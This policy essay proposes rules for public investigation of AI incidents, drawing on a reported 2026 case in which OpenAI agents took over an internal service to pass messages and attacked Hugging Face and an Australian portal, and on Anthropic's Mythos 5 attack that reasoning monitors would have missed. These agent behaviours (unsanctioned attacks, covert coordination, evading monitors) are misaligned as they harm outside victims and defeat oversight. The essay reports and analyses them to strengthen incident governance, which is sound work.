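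A better deadline for the report would be 24 hours after the first reasonable suspicion. The report should go to the victim as well as the investigator, and should give the facts but not the causes. Other people also need a way to report incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

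The developer must also preserve the evidence, because nobody else can reach it in time, but even a sensible repair can destroy some of it. On 6 July, after agents had taken over an internal service and used it to leave each other messages, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service. By OpenAI's account, this erased all the messages on the old copy. METR and Redwood saw only one transcript from before that date, so for the ten days before the switch they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

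Staff should copy the affected system before they clean it. If the danger is urgent, they can disconnect it at once and copy it afterwards. They should also send the investigator a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents, so that anyone can detect later changes. A fingerprint cannot reveal whether an agent altered the file before staff copied it. The duty to preserve evidence should cover the model too. OpenAI's decision to deactivate and encrypt its research model would be compatible with this, as long as the company kept the key and the investigator could order supervised runs.

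### Explaining and testing the system

Investigators need the developer's engineers to explain what they are looking at. OpenAI's transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so METR and Redwood estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. One researcher also told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That might explain why the agents took orders from each other so readily, but the agreement did not let the investigators pursue it.

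An outsider might never have thought to ask about that training, but an engineer who volunteers one lead can still withhold others. The investigator should therefore choose whom to interview and ask for the documents behind any important explanation. The developer should send specialists who took no part in the decisions under review, and the people who made those decisions should appear as witnesses. The company's lawyers should stay out of the working groups, as they do in NTSB investigations.

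Developers are also well equipped to run tests, though they may prefer tests that favour their own explanation. In one incident Anthropic examined, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs. A company that wanted to look good could have truthfully reported only that its model stopped by itself. To prevent this, the investigator should write down the test plan and what each result would mean before anyone runs the tests. The developer could suggest tests but would have to hand over every result, including those from tests it abandoned.

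Somebody also has to pay for the computing. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of credits in six days, equivalent to nearly 3% of the CSB's annual budget. OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could work. It let them process 40 million tokens a minute at first, then 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. Its safety filters for cyberattacks interfered with the analysis until it gave the investigators a version without the filters. OpenAI was helpful each time, but it could have refused to raise the limit or remove the filters.

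The law should require the developer to supply the computing power that the investigator reasonably orders for running the developer's models. An annual levy on all large developers could pay for the investigation's other costs. The investigator could then extend an inquiry without relying on the company's goodwill. A company that thought an order excessive could challenge it in court.

More money alone would not end investigators' reliance on the developer's model to read the transcripts. METR and Redwood used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to produce well over a thousand pages of analysis. Using a rival's model would remove that conflict of interest, but the rival's model might still treat whatever an agent wrote as true. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led them to classify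 the targets as simulated.

Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests a remedy. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of individual commands from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the attack. Investigators could therefore give one model only the actions and their results, give a model from a different developer the full transcript, and examine the cases where the two disagree. They should also read a random sample of the transcripts themselves, and plant known examples among the transcripts to measure how many the models miss. A developer would reasonably object to sending its secrets to a competitor, so investigators should choose a second model that they can run on their own machines.

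### Deciding the cause and checking the draft

The developer should submit its view of the causes in writing, so that other parties can respond, and leave the decision to the investigators. It may know of an explanation they have overlooked, but it also has the most to lose. Even a company acting in good faith can settle on an answer too early. Anthropic explained in September that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had limited its first analysis. It could have published the same facts in July without diagnosing the causes.

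Until the final report is published, a developer should publish what victims and users need to protect themselves, but not its opinion of the cause. In return, the investigator should publish the basic facts within about 30 days, since Tesla's complaint about having to stay silent for a year or more had some merit.

A developer that sees a draft can correct a wrong date or point out a password that somebody could misuse, but it can also press for gentler wording. METR and Redwood wrote part of their first draft on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI sent the unfinished document to their own accounts the next day. Drafts should stay on the investigators' systems. The developer should have one round of written comments, limited to factual errors and specific secrets, and the investigators should publish those comments with the changes they made in response. METR (2026) did something close to this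 when it published both the original and updated versions of its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with an appendix explaining the differences.

Some redactions will still be disputed. METR and Redwood calculated that resets of the agents' workspaces had lost 7.5% of what the agents did after finding the message board. Both thought this figure was too high, but OpenAI redacted their reasons as intellectual property. The figure is minor, but readers cannot check those reasons. The investigator should decide such disputes after giving the developer notice. The developer could ask a judge to review the decision in private within a short deadline, but would have to show what harm publication would do. For instructions that could help an attacker, the investigator should also consult an independent security expert, because the harm would fall on people other than the developer.

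The developer's last task is to answer the recommendations. It knows what a measure would cost and may have a better one, but it can also claim success too easily. Anthropic built a simulation based on its incidents, in which Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful act about 80% of the time. For two newer models, the rate was roughly 30%. A company asked to "reduce" this behaviour could correctly say it had, even though the behaviour was still common.

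A recommendation should name a measurable result and apply to later models too. The developer should reply publicly within 90 days, giving a completion date or a reason for refusing. The file should stay open until someone other than the developer has tested the change on scenarios the developer has not seen. Such tests have limits, and Anthropic is unsure how well its own simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

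### Victims, test builders and rivals

Affected outsiders should be parties to the investigation, because they often have evidence of their own. Hugging Face published a technical account of the attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, noticed that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud systems included an instruction to simulate the action without carrying it out (Fortune, 2026). That detail is more convincing coming from the victim than it would have been from OpenAI.

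According to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, Hugging Face still had to ask OpenAI for the rest of the evidence, the records of what the agents had done. It also asked for $100 million for cyber defence. OpenAI promised a technical report but had not publicly agreed to either request. As a party to the investigation, Hugging Face would have seen the facts about its own systems without having to bargain for them. But it should not help decide the cause, because its request for money gives it a stake in the outcome too.

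The firms that build the evaluations should also take part in the investigation. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations from the same outside partner, and ExploitGym's impossible tasks contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. A bereaved family should be able to see the facts and ask questions through the investigator. The NTSB's rules do not allow this.

Rival developers are more useful as witnesses. They can explain how they isolate their own tests, much as other cloud companies helped the cyber board judge Microsoft. They don't need to see OpenAI's secrets or join its working groups to do this. If a rival's model caused part of the harm, the rival should become a party for that part only. All developers should receive urgent findings quickly, since Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure.

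### The Hugging Face inquiry under these rules

These rules would have removed most of the limits that OpenAI set in 2026, but fewer of those caused by the size of the incident.

| Limit in 2026 | What the rules would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI chose the investigators, questions and dates | A public body would choose all three | It might have to hire the same few experts |
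| Staff decisions and training were out of scope | Managers would be witnesses, and investigators could examine the training | Staff who feared prosecution could refuse to answer |
| OpenAI erased messages on 6 July | It would copy them first | Agents might have altered them before the copy |
| Nobody could run the main model | Investigators could order supervised runs | Nobody could replay the whole group of agents |
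| A model from the attack did most of the reading | A second model, planted examples and a sample read by people | Far more material than people could read |
| OpenAI could redact the report | The investigator would decide, subject to a judge | Readers would still not see genuine secrets |
| The outsiders made no recommendations | The investigator would publish some and check the results | OpenAI could refuse them |

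If near misses counted, OpenAI's duty to report would have begun by 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over the internal service. The attack on Hugging Face started six days later. No agency could have finished an investigation in that time, but OpenAI's staff would have had to explain to an outsider why it was safe to restart the tests, which might have made them wait.

A public investigator could also have looked for other victims. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the agents attacked one service besides Hugging Face. METR and Redwood's terms did not cover whether agents had used the message board to attack other targets.

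The rules would probably have slowed the investigation, since NTSB investigations often take more than a year. A preliminary account within 30 days would partly offset the delay, but it would probably contain less about the agents' reasoning than METR and Redwood published in August.

### Would compulsion make companies less open?

Companies might respond to compulsory investigations by bringing in lawyers, writing less down and handing over only what an order requires. Events in 2026 offer some support for this fear. OpenAI showed its invited investigators far more than California says it received. An order covering only the three incidents Anthropic had already disclosed might have missed the fourth, which the company found while preparing for METR.

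However, California could punish OpenAI as well as compel it, so the comparison cannot show which power made the company guarded. The CSB, which can compel but not punish, got cooperation from BP but faced years of resistance from Transocean. An investigator therefore needs compulsory powers for the companies that resist.

Dixon and Frase point to evidence from other sectors that mandatory reporting is associated with higher reporting rates, a more positive safety culture and fewer adverse events. This is evidence against the idea that legal duties always make organisations secretive. But the evidence is only correlational, and filing a report is much less intrusive than undergoing an investigation.

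Voluntary access can also reduce openness, because investigators who depend on a company's invitations may tell the public less. An investigator with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about future invitations than METR and Redwood did when they drafted their report. The choice is partly a matter of weighing this risk against the risk that a company legally required to give access will tell investigators less. Omissions from a public report are harder to detect, because only the investigators can know what they left out.

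The law can reduce the first problem by requiring developers to hand over records while protecting what staff say in interviews, as England does in health care. It should also require developers to keep logs, so that they can't respond by writing less down, and to disclose relevant material without being asked, as NTSB parties must. No one has yet tried this combination on an AI developer, so its effect on candour is uncertain. Companies could still invite outsiders to investigate smaller incidents.

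### Which incidents deserve a full inquiry

An investigator could not examine every AI incident in depth. One public database held 547 incidents by September 2023, according to Dixon and Frase, who left the definition of a "significant" incident for later work. Legal definitions are not much help in choosing which incidents to investigate, because legislators wrote them to decide what companies must report. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's definition depends mainly on harm that has already happened. They also find that other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

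Three kinds of event seem to justify a full inquiry:

- a death or serious injury to which an AI system may have contributed, if it points to a danger that investigators have not already examined
- a breach of outside systems by an AI agent that no person had told to attack them
- a loss of control that the developer failed to notice, or could not stop, for more than a day, even if it hurt nobody

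The attack on Hugging Face meets the second and third tests, and Mythos 5's attack meets at least the second. A Waymo car passing one school bus would meet none, so a short inquiry would be enough unless it kept happening. The condition on deaths is there because a popular chatbot may have spoken to many people who later died. Coroners could examine these cases individually and refer any in which they see something new.

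The investigator also has to decide what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. Anthropic grouped seven test runs into four incidents because four of the runs involved attacks on the same company. It makes more sense for an investigator to group cases by their likely cause. One inquiry could then cover OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control, even if none of them would justify an inquiry alone.

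Arnold and Llerena want investigations "bound to the incident". This would protect a company from an open-ended search of its files, but a narrow reading would repeat a mistake of 2026, when the outside inquiry left out the agents' message boards from May. An investigation should cover anything that could have contributed to the incident, however early it happened, and nothing else. Developers also need protection from an investigator with political motives, so the board should vote on each full inquiry and publish its reasons.

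### When the harm crosses a border

OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government portal, so the victims were in one country and most of the evidence was in another. The British institute's incident is even more awkward, because a British public body had run an American company's model. Investigators in either country would have known only part of what happened.

Under an international code, when a ship has an accident in another country's waters, that country and the country where the ship is registered consult on which of them will lead the investigation. For AI incidents, the country where the developer keeps its records should usually lead, because its investigators can enforce orders there. The country that suffered the harm should have its own representative on the team, with access to the evidence and the right to publish a dissent. A government whose own testers were involved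 should let another country lead.

Within the United States, Arnold and Llerena would give one federal agency priority, while the coalition behind the September letter wants states to keep the power to make stronger rules. Both could get what they want if the federal investigator had priority in investigating causes and shared the records and test results, but not the protected interviews, with the states.

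An international arrangement would depend heavily on the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Until the United States has a public investigator, Australian or British officials have no counterpart there to work with. They can demand answers from a company that does business in their country, but they would probably need an invitation, as METR and Redwood did, to examine its systems in California.
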